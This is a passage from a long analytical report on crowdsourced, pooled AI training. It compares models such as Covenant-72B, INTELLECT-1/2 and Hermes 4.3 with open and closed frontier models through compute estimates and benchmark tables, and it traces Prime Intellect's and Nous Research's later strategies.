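However, labs have largely stopped publishing the figures needed for such estimates, so some runs may be larger than the largest known one. Epoch AI estimates that Claude Opus 4 took 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, but calls the figure speculative. If the usual 5-fold growth continued through 2026, the frontier would now be about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, more than 5,000 times the compute used to train Covenant-72B. The hardware for such a run exists, since the Atlanta site alone could complete it in about 100 days.

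Covenant-72B also used far less training compute than models well below the record. Epoch AI projected that about 30 models would have passed 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, and more than 200 by the start of 2030. A pool would need 200 times the compute used for Covenant-72B to reach that threshold.

Even a pool that matched one final run would lack the computing power behind the labs' experiments, which is considerable according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

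According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, SpaceX's Colossus 2 was the largest datacenter in November 2026. Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has only 7% of Colossus 2's computing capacity. So even a very large technology company that makes its own chips can end up far behind the leader, and a crowdsourced pool lacks such a company's factories and budget.

Two limits might slow the labs, and the first is how long a training run can last. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs. Runs cannot keep getting longer indefinitely, and Epoch AI suggests that growth could slow after 2027. If runs stopped getting longer, growth would fall from 5-fold a year to about 2.9-fold. A pool that kept growing 5-fold a year would then gain on the frontier, but it would take about 13 years to close a 1,000-fold gap. Labs could also compensate by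 using more chips.

The other limit is electricity, which labs can address as a crowd would, by spreading a training run over many sites. Epoch AI described an example with 23 datacenters near American power plants, connected by 4,800 kilometres of dedicated fibre. Together they would draw 10 gigawatts and could perform 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days, 100 times the total used to train Grok 4. The servers would cost around $150 billion, five times the value of all Bitcoin mining equipment, but the network would cost only about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the datacenters.

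### A Grok 4-sized run on graphics cards

Pluralis-8B gives a basis for estimating how many ordinary graphics cards a frontier run would take. Avraham and colleagues measured 3.08 × 10²² FLOP over 40 days, with about 61 outside machines and 44 of Pluralis's own online at a time.

1. Forty days is 3.46 million seconds, so the pool averaged 8.9 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.
2. Performing 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days requires 5.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s.
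3. That is about 6,500 times Pluralis-8B's average speed.
4. Multiplying 105 GPUs by 6,500 gives about 680,000.

This figure already accounts for time lost to slow connections and spare machines, because it is based on the work the pool actually did. It leaves out the penalty that arises when many copies of the model drift apart. The total rises to about a million GPUs with the 1.5-fold penalty measured for 8 copies, and to 4 million with Epoch AI's rough 6-fold estimate for 10,000 copies. If every machine performed only as well as the average contributor's, the run would need about 980,000 GPUs even without a drift penalty.

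Folding@home had more devices than this example needs, although few of them would have met Pluralis's entry requirements. The largest crowd Pluralis has assembled is much smaller. Pluralis Research's *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack* reports that more than 1,700 consumer GPUs took part in an earlier run with a 7.5-billion-parameter model. The example would need 400 times as many, all online at once.

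Turnover would be another problem. Contributors to Pluralis-8B stayed for about three days on average, so keeping 680,000 places filled for 100 days would require more than 20 million arrivals. Pluralis set its server to limit how quickly machines could join, because each arrival disturbed the machines' shared directory. Nobody knows how that system would perform with more than 200,000 arrivals a day.

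The 680,000 figure is also for a run the size of Grok 4. If frontier training has since grown fivefold, matching a frontier run would take 3.4 million such GPUs, not counting any drift penalty.

### Better algorithms and cheaper chips

Optimists can reply that the problem is smaller than it looks in FLOP, because developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less compute. Epoch AI also expects pooled runs not to trail very far behind, because of better algorithms and more efficient hardware.

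Suppose, for illustration, that better methods make each FLOP worth 3 times as much every year. A pool that never grew beyond Covenant-72B's size could then train a model as good as Grok 4 in a little over six years. If the pool's compute also grew 5-fold a year, its effective compute would grow 15-fold, and it would get there in

ln(1,000) ÷ ln(15) ≈ 2.6 years,

or around the end of 2028, compared with more than four years on compute growth alone.

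These improvements help anyone who wants an open model that can do a particular job, but they don't help a pool catch up, because the labs can use them too. If the labs' compute also grew 5-fold a year, they would again be 1,000 times ahead by the time the pool reached Grok 4's level.

The labs may even gain more, since they pay for many of the experiments and can keep the results private. Transformer notes that Grok 4 had more pre-training data than any earlier model but was not judged markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Some observers suspect that xAI lacked algorithmic improvements that its competitors had, though optimists could take the result as evidence that sheer compute matters less than it used to. A pool would lack those improvements too, and have a thousandth of xAI's compute, unless someone published the better methods. Companies that release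 open models sometimes publish their methods, which a pool can then adopt for free.

Cruz argues that pools can use cheaper, older chips that frontier labs no longer want, and hopes to rent interruptible spot instances at discounts of up to 90%. One copy of Orion-100B ran on 16 A100s for $20 an hour, compared with $50 an hour for one of Covenant-72B's servers.

That lowers the cost of entry, but not the cost per FLOP. Orion-100B's 48 GPUs together cost $60 an hour and delivered about 4.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, including pauses for synchronization, or roughly 2.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar. Covenant-72B got between 2 and 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar at the rental price that Cruz quotes, depending on whether the reserve servers count. The old chips cost less per hour because they were slower. A 90% discount would change the comparison considerably, but Macrocosmos had not yet trained a model this way when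 it published the results, and a pool that rented hundreds of thousands of discounted GPUs would probably use up the spare capacity that made them cheap.

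## Test scores: how crowd-trained models compare with open and closed leaders

The large pooled runs have produced models that range from barely better than guessing to roughly level with a good open model of 2023. Lidin and colleagues tested three of these models on seven sets of multiple-choice questions. They compared them with three models trained in ordinary clusters: two versions of Meta's LLaMA-2, from 2023, and the LLM360 project's K2, which has 65 billion parameters. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

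| Test | INTELLECT-1 | Consilience 40B | Covenant-72B | K2 | LLaMA-2-7B | LLaMA-2-70B | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 32.7 | 24.2 | 67.1 | 65.5 | 41.7 | 65.6 | 25 |
| HellaSwag | 70.3 | 63.7 | 80.6 | 82.9 | 76.2 | 84.3 | 25 |
| WinoGrande | 63.3 | 57.0 | 75.9 | 76.4 | 69.4 | 80.4 | 50 |
| ARC-Challenge | 44.8 | 31.1 | 56.8 | 53.8 | 45.1 | 57.4 | 25 |
| ARC-Easy | 71.8 | 55.8 | 80.9 | 76.0 | 73.8 | 79.6 | 25 |
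| PIQA | 77.4 | 76.1 | 81.6 | 82.5 | 78.7 | 82.6 | 50 |
| OpenBookQA | 43.8 | 35.2 | 44.0 | 48.0 | 44.2 | 49.4 | 25 |
| Average | 57.7 | 49.0 | 69.6 | 69.3 | 61.3 | 71.3 | 32 |

MMLU has about 14,000 questions in 57 subjects, from school mathematics to law and medicine. In HellaSwag, the model picks the most plausible continuation of a short everyday scene. The other tests cover school science, practical knowledge and the meaning of ambiguous sentences.

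Covenant-72B scored slightly higher than K2 and LLaMA-2-70B on MMLU and lower than both on HellaSwag. Its average score is level with K2's and about two points below LLaMA-2-70B's, although the model used 12% less compute than K2 and about 40% less than LLaMA-2-70B.

Covenant-72B gained its lead on MMLU in the last 1.3% of its training. Before that phase it scored 62.5, below both comparison models. Covenant AI then switched from ordinary web text to a better mixture, more than a quarter of which was examples of instructions and answers. The MMLU score rose to 67.1, while HellaSwag fell slightly, from 81.4 to 80.6. The company took this technique from work published in 2024, too late for Meta to use in training LLaMA-2.

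Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparisons are "not fully controlled", because the models differ in their data, training recipes and amounts of text. They suspect that these differences, rather than the internet links, explain the weaker results on HellaSwag and WinoGrande. They may be right, but the same differences could also explain the lead on MMLU. By Epoch AI's rule, pooling would have reduced this run's efficiency about 1.7-fold. Better data could easily hide a loss of that size, though the scores do show that pooling didn't ruin the model.

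The two earlier models did much worse. Both scored below LLaMA-2-7B on all seven tests. INTELLECT-1 had about 70% of that model's training compute, so its scores are not surprising. Consilience 40B had about 3.5 times LLaMA-2-7B's compute but still scored below INTELLECT-1 on every test. Its MMLU score matches random guessing, though its 63.7 on HellaSwag shows it had learned a good deal about language. Lidin and colleagues tested a version from the project's first run and described the training as ongoing, so a finished model might do better.

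### The chat version of Covenant-72B

Outside the pooled run, Covenant AI also trained Covenant-72B on another 14.8 billion tokens, mostly conversations and worked examples, to make a chat model. It beat LLaMA-2-70B's chat version on 8 of 13 tests but beat K2's on only 4.

| Test | Covenant-72B-Chat | K2-Chat | LLaMA-2-70B-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following precise instructions) | 64.7 | 45.5 | 40.7 |
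| MATH (competition problems) | 26.3 | 19.1 | 10.7 |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 63.9 | 79.0 | 52.2 |
| BBH (varied reasoning puzzles) | 55.0 | 69.8 | 63.2 |
| MuSR (puzzles told as long stories) | 39.7 | 46.6 | 48.7 |

On MuSR, even LLaMA-2-7B's chat version did slightly better, with 40.2. The large lead over LLaMA-2 on IFEval may also be overstated. Lidin and colleagues ran Meta's chat models without the conversation format they were trained to use, because it didn't fit the test prompts, and this may have lowered the models' scores.

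Covenant AI's published sample answers include a correct solution to a short logic puzzle, a workshop timetable and the opening of a mystery novel. People already used chatbots for such tasks in 2023. Covenant AI left out training examples with step-by-step reasoning, which today's leading models depend on heavily, so better post-training could probably improve the model a good deal.

### Why a 2023 baseline flatters the result

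LLaMA-2-70B was well behind the frontier even when Meta released it in July 2023. SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, combined four benchmarks into a single score, with the best result of the period set to 100. OpenAI's closed model GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7, and LLaMA-2-70B scored 39.9.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) allows comparisons over a longer period. Epoch AI calculates it by combining results from many benchmarks into one scale. The difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 is roughly 8 points. The table lists some of Epoch AI's scores and compute estimates.

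| Model | Weights | Released | Training FLOP | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | closed | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126.0 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | open | July 2023 | 8.4 × 10²² | 98.0 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | open | July 2023 | 8.1 × 10²³ | 113.1 |
| Phi-3-mini | open | April 2024 | 7.5 × 10²² | 116.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | open | June 2024 | 4.3 × 10²³ | 119.5 |
| Grok 4 | closed | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147.4 |
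| Kimi K2.5 | open | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148.2 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | closed | April 2026 | not known | 159.4 |

Google's Gemma 2 9B used slightly less training compute than Covenant-72B (4.8 × 10²³ FLOP) and scores six points above LLaMA-2-70B. The comparison somewhat favours Google, because Gemma's compute total excludes the larger model it learned from. Still, by 2024 developers could get better results from the same compute, and a comparison with LLaMA-2 doesn't show how much of that progress Covenant-72B missed.

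People choosing a model also have a much smaller option that scores above the LLaMA-2-70B baseline. Microsoft's Phi-3-mini has 3.8 billion parameters, a nineteenth as many as Covenant-72B, and can run on a laptop. It was free to download two years before Covenant-72B was finished.

### INTELLECT-1 and Pluralis-8B

Epoch AI estimates that INTELLECT-1 would have an ECI of about 98, based on the results its developers reported. That is about the same as Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a small programming model from Alibaba released around the same time with similar training compute. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that pooling reduces quality only modestly, but a programming model is a poor comparison for a general one. LLaMA-2-7B also has an ECI of 98, and INTELLECT-1 did worse than that model on all seven tests above, so the estimate may be slightly high.

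Pluralis did not aim for a state-of-the-art model with Pluralis-8B. Avraham and colleagues judged it by its training loss, which doesn't show what the model can do. Loss also depends on the text being predicted, and Pluralis trained the model only on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages selected for educational value. Its loss therefore can't be compared directly with that of a model trained on other data.

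Pluralis-8B's abilities are hard to guess from its training compute. Company models that Epoch AI lists with roughly as much compute (2.3 to 4.5 × 10²² FLOP) have ECI scores ranging from 93 to 107, largely because some developers had much better data. Without benchmark results, nobody can tell whether Pluralis-8B is better or worse than INTELLECT-1.

### The open frontier in late 2026

The best open models score far higher than any of these crowd-trained models. The leader in early December 2026 was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured its lag from the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score. On the index Raschka used, Kimi scored 337 points, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.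 The closed leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

A lag measured this way grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on November 4. Earlier leading open models, including Meta's Llama 3.1 405B (71 days) and DeepSeek-R1 (130 days), were about two to six months behind at release. Raschka notes that the closed labs may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released.

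Other overall measures give similar results. Epoch AI found that open models lagged closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026. It counts an open model as having caught up once the closed model is no longer significantly better. If the open model has to score higher, the lag is six months.

Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) compared open and closed models by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by the time a person would need. By this measure, open models were about 4.4 months behind, and closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long. Mozilla favours open software, but its figure agrees with Epoch AI's. AI researcher Nathan Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects, estimated that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had cut the gap from 6–9 months to perhaps 3–5.

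The gap between open and closed models is wider on tests with private questions. In October, the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) changed its main index so that 60% uses private questions or answers, and made several of the tests harder. The gap between the best open model and the leader grew from 3 points to 12, with Kimi K3.1 Pro scoring 46 and Claude Opus 5.5 scoring 58. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models lagged by four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. One likely reason is that developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or not.

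Results also vary by subject. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* ranked GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, as the best open model for computer security work. The gap between open and closed models in security had been shrinking earlier that year, according to a British government study described in Clark's *Import AI 465* (2026). Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. Taken together, these measures put the best open models about three to ten months behind the best closed ones.

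### Who trained the leading open models

Companies made all of the best open models. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists 18 important open-weight releases from February 2023 to August 2026. These models came from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba, MiniMax, Moonshot, Z.ai and OpenAI, and none was crowd-trained.

These companies train in datacenters. Meta, for example, trained Llama 3 405B on 16,384 H100s (Avraham et al.). DeepSeek also used a cluster for V3, and adapted the training to chips with slower internal links than usual. The newest models are larger still. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). At 12 bytes per parameter, training a single copy of such a model takes about 34 terabytes of memory. With Covenant-72B's method, each participant would need more than 20 servers with eight B200s each.

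Kimi K2.5 scores about the same as Grok 4, which came out half a year earlier, but Moonshot used only about a ninetieth of the compute. (Epoch AI considers its estimate for Grok 4 speculative.) DeepSeek's V4-Pro, from April 2026, used 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 20 times as much as Covenant-72B. To match the open leaders of early 2026, a crowdsourced pool would therefore need 12 to 20 times Covenant-72B's compute, compared with about 1,000 times for Grok 4. It would also need data and post-training as good as Moonshot's or DeepSeek's.

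Many people already use open-weight models. Mozilla reports that in August 2026, eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, had open weights.

### How many years behind is the best crowd-trained model?

Covenant-72B has the best published scores of any model that a crowd has pre-trained. (INTELLECT-3 and Hermes 4.3 don't count here, because both began as models that other companies had pre-trained.) It has no ECI score, but its lag can be estimated in three steps:

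1. Covenant-72B does about as well as LLaMA-2-70B, so its ECI should be about 113.
2. The first closed model known to have scored higher is GPT-4, with 126 in March 2023. Epoch AI has no scores for earlier closed models, so one of them may have passed 113 sooner.
3. Covenant AI announced its model in March 2026. It was therefore at least three years behind the closed frontier.

If no better crowd-trained model has appeared since, the lag is now at least three years and eight months. Covenant-72B trailed company-made open models by two years and eight months when it was announced, counting from the release of LLaMA-2-70B in July 2023.

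The first step is the weakest, because it rests on seven old tests and an uncontrolled comparison. But the conclusion would hold even if that step were off by a fairly large amount. Epoch AI's uncertainty range for LLaMA-2-70B is 109 to 117, well below GPT-4's score. To shorten the lag, Covenant-72B would need an ECI above 126. Training as efficient as Gemma 2 9B's might add six points. Better post-training might add another seven, as much as DeepSeek gained by turning V3 into the reasoning model R1. Even with both, Covenant-72B would only be about level with GPT-4.

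### Should a first demonstration be judged by its rate of improvement?

The best MMLU score for a model trained on pooled computing power rose from 32.7 to 67.1 in about 15 months. Advocates can argue that these are early attempts, so their progress matters more than the scores themselves. That is a fair way to judge a new technology, but frontier models were also improving.

| | Late 2024 | March 2026 | Gain |
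|---|---|---|---|
| Best pooled model | about 98 (INTELLECT-1) | about 113 (Covenant-72B) | 15 |
| Best closed model | 136.7 (o1-mini) | 157.7 (GPT-5.4 Pro) | 21 |
| Gap | 39 | 45 | |

By this estimate, the gap grew by about six ECI points. Each pooled score could be off by about four points, so the gap may have stayed the same or even shrunk slightly, but there is no sign that it was closing quickly.

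The comparison with company-made open models is less favourable to the pools. Meta released LLaMA-13B, which scores 99.6, in February 2023 and LLaMA-2-70B five months later. The pools took 15 months to make about the same gain. INTELLECT-1 was about 21 months behind the company-made models, and Covenant-72B was 32 months behind. Progress has also been unsteady. Consilience 40B, which came between those two, did worse than INTELLECT-1 despite having much more compute.

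The reply is stronger as an argument about what a pool could do next. Much of Covenant-72B's shortfall seems to come from its data and post-training, which organizers can improve without recruiting more machines. Microsoft's Phi-4, an open model from December 2024, scores 131 and used about twice as much compute as Covenant-72B. Microsoft relied heavily on text generated by larger models, and a pool could do the same if the owners of those models allowed it. A pool that matched Phi-4 in early 2027 would be about two and a half years behind the closed frontier, which passed that level in September 2024.

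## Company histories: what Prime Intellect and Nous Research did after their first runs

Prime Intellect and Nous Research each did one large pre-training run on pooled machines, then turned to something else. Their later choices are useful evidence because the companies know how much trouble those runs caused and what they cost. If a company could have used pooled machines again but rented a cluster instead, it probably had a reason to prefer the cluster.

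But a startup does what it can afford, finish and sell, so its choice of a cluster doesn't prove that pooled training can't work. Both companies also changed course while the field was turning to reasoning models, which developers train with reinforcement learning (RL). They began building on other companies' models, but a small developer might do that on any hardware. Prime Intellect's return from pooled machines to a cluster is much more relevant to the advocates' claim.

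### INTELLECT-2: why RL suits scattered machines

Prime Intellect launched INTELLECT-2 in April 2025, less than five months after releasing INTELLECT-1. It used reinforcement learning to make QwQ-32B, Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, better at mathematics and programming. The company argued in its launch post, *INTELLECT-2*, that this kind of training gave decentralized projects their first chance of reaching state-of-the-art performance.

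Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025), in *INTELLECT-2*, the run's technical report, describe how it worked:

1. Prime Intellect's training cluster sends the current weights to relay servers, and the contributors' machines (workers) download them.
2. A fixed formula assigns problems to each worker, so that nobody can pick the easy ones.
3. The model writes 16 attempts at each problem. A program on the worker's machine gives an attempt 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
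4. The worker uploads the attempts, and validators check that it ran the right model.
5. When 4,096 useful attempts have arrived, the training cluster adjusts the weights.

In the last step, the cluster compares each attempt with the others at the same problem. An attempt's advantage is roughly

A = its score − the average score of the group.

If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, each of those has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one has −0.25. The cluster then trains the model to be more likely to write the right ones and less likely to write the wrong ones. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from them and the workers have to try more problems.

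The workers never need to exchange anything with one another, since one machine's attempt at a geometry problem doesn't depend on another's, so a slow machine doesn't hold up the rest. Workers can also use a slightly outdated copy of the model, because changing the weights doesn't affect whether a solution written 40 minutes ago is correct. Jaghouar and colleagues tested this with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Even when the workers' copies were four steps old, the model improved as fast as it did with no delay.

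INTELLECT-2 used a delay of two steps. In the main run, sending out the weights took 14 minutes on average and collecting a batch of checked attempts took another 29, for a total of 43 minutes. The training cluster needed about 21 minutes per step, so two steps took almost as long as sending and collecting, and the cluster was rarely idle.

Producing attempts also takes much less memory than training. The model fits in about 64 gigabytes at 2 bytes per parameter, but training it at 12 bytes per parameter takes about 384. According to Prime Intellect's launch post, a machine with four RTX 3090s, older gaming cards with 24 gigabytes each, was enough to take part.

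A household connection would have been more of a problem. Each new set of weights was 62 gigabytes, and sending that in 14 minutes requires about 590 Mb/s. At 100 Mb/s, the download takes 83 minutes, or nearly four training steps. The relay servers kept only the last five versions of the weights, and the system usually rejected attempts generated with outdated versions.

Checking strangers' work takes little computation. The worker's software records a compact fingerprint of the model's internal state every 32 tokens, which slows the worker by about 1%. The validator then runs the finished text through the correct model and compares the fingerprints. This is up to 100 times faster than generating the text, because a model generates one token at a time but can process a finished text all at once. Other checks detect workers that cut their answers short to save effort. The system expels and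 penalizes workers that fail a check.

Jaghouar and colleagues report that the workers did about 4.5 times as much computation as the training cluster (elsewhere they say four times), so roughly four-fifths of the computation could come from contributors. The researchers expect that share to grow, because on harder problems a model has to make more attempts for each one worth learning from.

### What the pool added to Alibaba's model

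The size of the pool is unclear because the technical report gives no node count. Jaghouar and colleagues thank 18 contributors, and two of the online handles match names on the report's author list. One contributor can run many machines, so there could have been far more than 18 nodes. At least some of the workers were servers full of H100s, which returned results sooner than weaker machines did.

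Anyone with suitable hardware could become a worker, but Prime Intellect kept control of the training cluster, the validators, the relay servers and the software that assigned the work.

The finished model was only slightly better than the one it started from.

| Test | QwQ-32B | INTELLECT-2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 76.6 | 78.8 | +2.2 |
| AIME 2025 | 64.8 | 64.9 | +0.1 |
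| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 66.1 | 67.8 | +1.7 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 66.3 | 66.8 | +0.5 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.4 | 81.5 | −1.9 |

AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so the largest gain is less than one extra problem solved. The run also aimed to let users set how long the model thinks before it answers, but the model did not learn to keep to those limits.

Jaghouar and colleagues attribute the small gains to Alibaba's extensive earlier RL training of QwQ-32B, which they suspect also made the model harder to train further without breaking it. Prime Intellect's *INTELLECT-2 Release* (2025) suggests that a better base model, such as Alibaba's newer Qwen3, might have improved more. This explanation is plausible, so the scores are weak evidence about the effect of pooling itself. Prime Intellect did not train the same model on a cluster for comparison, and its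 test with the 1.5-billion-parameter model measured only the effect of delay.

INTELLECT-2 was also an early test of the federations that Clark (2025) thought might emerge. It was good for its size, but nearly all of its ability came from Alibaba. A rough estimate of the computation gives the same picture:

1. Suppose the attempts averaged 10,000 tokens, the longest thinking limit in the main run. Training on 4,096 of them takes 6 × 32 billion × 41 million ≈ 7.9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.
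2. Prime Intellect's experiments lasted two weeks. At 22 minutes a step, that allows about 900 steps, or 7 × 10²¹ FLOP.
3. The workers did 4.5 times as much, or about 3 × 10²² FLOP.
4. Alibaba had pre-trained Qwen2.5, from which QwQ-32B descends, on 18 trillion tokens. For 32 billion parameters, that takes about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The contributors therefore added about 1% to the computing power Alibaba had already used. If the attempts were three times as long, the figure would be only about 3%.

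### From 1,253 pooled GPUs to a cluster of 512

In Prime Intellect's next pooled project, contributors ran existing models, including DeepSeek-R1, instead of training a new one. The models wrote 4 million worked answers that developers could use as training data. According to Prime Intellect's *SYNTHETIC-2 Release* (2025), 1,253 GPUs joined within three days.

The company lists 49 servers with eight H200s each and 43 with eight H100s each, a total of 736 GPUs, or 59% of the pool. These servers would have supplied about nine-tenths of the pool's peak speed even if the other 517 GPUs had all been RTX 4090s. Contributors could bring their own machines or, as in INTELLECT-1, rent GPUs from Prime Intellect and donate the time.

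In July 2025, after this project, Prime Intellect promised another distributed RL run to show that the approach could produce state-of-the-art models, and also mentioned a coming model called INTELLECT-3. It released INTELLECT-3 that November, having trained it on a single cluster of 512 H200s, in 64 servers with fast dedicated links. The company started from GLM-4.5-Air, a 106-billion-parameter model from Z.ai. According to Prime Intellect's *INTELLECT-3*, the work took two months, including trial runs. The company released the weights, the training software and the tasks, which made INTELLECT-3 considerably more open than most open-weight models.

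Prime Intellect did not explain in the announcement why it used a cluster, but the amount of computing power needed and the length of the run may have been among the reasons. Going by the company's own figures, SYNTHETIC-2 could have delivered at most 90,000 GPU-hours, even if every GPU had stayed for all three days, while the cluster had about 740,000 available over two months. Contributors who lend a server for a weekend might not lend it for two months.

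The model was also a poor fit for the INTELLECT-2 method. GLM-4.5-Air uses only some of its parameters for each token, but a worker still has to download and store all of them. At 2 bytes per parameter, that is 212 gigabytes, which would take 48 minutes to send at INTELLECT-2's speed. The weights alone would fill almost nine 24-gigabyte gaming cards. Contributors can split a model among several machines, as some did in SYNTHETIC-2, but then the machines again need good connections to each other.

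The tasks also changed between INTELLECT-2 and INTELLECT-3. INTELLECT-2's workers ran short programs the model wrote to solve simple coding problems. Jaghouar and colleagues warned that harder tasks, in which a model works with files, would need stronger protection for the contributors' machines. INTELLECT-3 included software engineering tasks, for which Prime Intellect built a system that started thousands of isolated environments at once. A company can run such a system much more easily on its own cluster than on strangers' computers.

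Prime Intellect kept some of its work on pooled training after the move. The cluster ran a newer version of INTELLECT-2's RL software, and the model that produced the attempts was still a few steps out of date. Prime Intellect says that allowing this lag is the only practical way to scale up RL on long tasks, because otherwise all the GPUs have to wait for the slowest attempt. So a technique that made RL possible on scattered machines also makes it more efficient in a datacenter, and frontier labs can use it too. Meta had already used a one-step version for Llama 4, according to the INTELLECT-2 launch post.

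### What Prime Intellect sells now

In April 2024, Fortune reported that Prime Intellect's platform was meant to let researchers collaborate on open-source models. By 2026, the company's main business was helping companies adapt existing models. *Lab*, launched that February, lets customers train a model with reinforcement learning (RL) without running their own GPU cluster (*Introducing Lab*, 2026). In an interview on Sequoia Capital's *Building the GitHub for RL Environments*, co-founder Johannes Hagemann described large-scale pre-training as something the company had done "in the past", though it had also helped another lab pre-train large open models.

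In June, Prime Intellect joined the Nemotron Coalition, through which Nvidia and its partners develop open models. The same day, it announced that customers could post-train Nvidia's Nemotron 3 on Lab. Nvidia's investment arm took part in Prime Intellect's $130 million funding round in July, which valued the company at $1 billion (Axios, 2026). SiliconANGLE's *Prime Intellect raises $130M at $1B valuation for its AI training platform* (2026) describes the platform as a cloud service for customizing open models.

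Prime Intellect's business is growing fast. Its post *$130M Series A to Build the Open Superintelligence Stack* reports more than 6,000 customers and over $100 million in annualized revenue. The post also revises the argument for open AI. The company says pre-training concentrated frontier AI in a few labs, but RL "breaks that open" because companies can train models on their own products. On this account, openness comes from customers owning their models, and it no longer matters who owns the GPUs. The post's plans include "ever-larger compute clusters" but no pooled training.

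Its best example is the finance company Ramp, which used Lab to train a 35-billion-parameter model to search spreadsheets. Prime Intellect reports that the model beat Anthropic's much larger Claude Opus at this task, which supports the "good enough" case for open models. However, the Ramp co-CEO who praises the result in the post is also an investor in Prime Intellect.

Prime Intellect's products in late 2026 still include GPUs, but customers rent them one at a time or as dedicated clusters, according to the company's page *Own Your Intelligence*. One training job shown on that page took about 11 hours on 128 Nvidia GB200 chips. The company's newest product is a coding agent, Prime Agent. *Rewriting Prime Agent in Rust* (Thomas, Müller and Karten, 2026) describes how more than 2,000 copies of the agent rewrote its code in two weeks. The copies ran on GLM-5.3, another Z.ai model, which Prime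 Intellect serves to customers.

Prime Intellect has probably stopped pooled training. Its blog listed no such run between SYNTHETIC-2 in July 2025 and early June 2026, and neither the July funding announcement nor the product pages offer one. The company does not seem to have announced that it has stopped, so it could still be researching pooled training or planning another run.

Prime Intellect has also changed its vocabulary. Its blog index now lists its 2024 manifesto, *State-of-the-art in Decentralized Training*, as "State-of-the-Art in Globally-Distributed Training". Jaghouar and colleagues wrote that they had designed the RL software for decentralized training, but in the release post for the same model, the company describes it as software for "multi-datacenter training". These changes may just be marketing, for instance to avoid an association with cryptocurrency, but "multi-datacenter"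 describes most of the machines that took part more accurately.

### Nous Research and Hermes 4.3

Nous Research kept its network but began using it for a different purpose. When it ended the Consilience 40B run, Nous said the run had shown that people could pre-train a large model over the internet, and that the company was now moving "from provability to performance". Lidin and colleagues found that the model scored no better than guessing on general knowledge, which suggests why a fresh start was attractive.

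Nous still planned to pre-train its next foundation models, and would first run smaller experiments in parallel on Psyche to find a better mixture of general text, code and mathematics for them. In the meantime, it would use the network to post-train Seed-OSS-36B, an open model from ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. Nous chose it partly because it was small enough to run on a personal computer and was better at reasoning and using tools than Meta's Llama models.

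The result was Hermes 4.3, the latest in Nous's line of chat models and the first finished product that it post-trained entirely on Psyche. Nous appears to have used supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example answers. This was in one respect a harder test than INTELLECT-2, because Psyche's nodes trained the model themselves and had to exchange updates as in pre-training, while INTELLECT-2's RL workers only wrote attempts.

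Nous trained the model twice, once on Psyche and once in the ordinary centralized way. The company's *Introducing Hermes 4.3* reports that exchanging updates did not slow training and that the Psyche version did better on a set of tests, but it gives no scores. Nous did release the centrally trained model along with its evaluations, so outsiders can check the result.

The comparison is more useful than most companies' claims about their own methods, but it doesn't isolate the effect of pooling. The centralized run used AdamW, a standard optimizer, while the Psyche run used Nous's own DisTrO. The better result could therefore come from the optimizer, which Nous could also have used in a single datacenter, or from chance, since there was only one run of each kind. Still, the result suggests that spreading the work did no serious harm to a 36-billion-parameter model during post-training.

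The 24 nodes were in datacenters, and each was probably a powerful server. Together they processed 144,000 tokens per second, which for 36 billion parameters takes

6 × 36 billion × 144,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s.

That is 1.3 × 10¹⁵ per node, more than the advertised peak speed of an H100, so each node must have had several GPUs or newer ones. Nous did not say who owned the nodes. It wrote that Psyche "can dramatically reduce the cost" of training frontier-level models but gave no cost for either run.

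Hermes 4.3 is thus evidence that about two dozen servers in different places can replace one cluster. It provides no evidence about home computers, or about whether a crowd would have supplied the servers if Nous had not arranged for them.

Psyche's state in late 2026 is hard to establish. Investors still valued Nous enough to hold talks with it that July, but that isn't evidence that anyone was using the network. It is also unclear what became of the foundation models Nous had promised.

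### Did they abandon the claim or narrow it?

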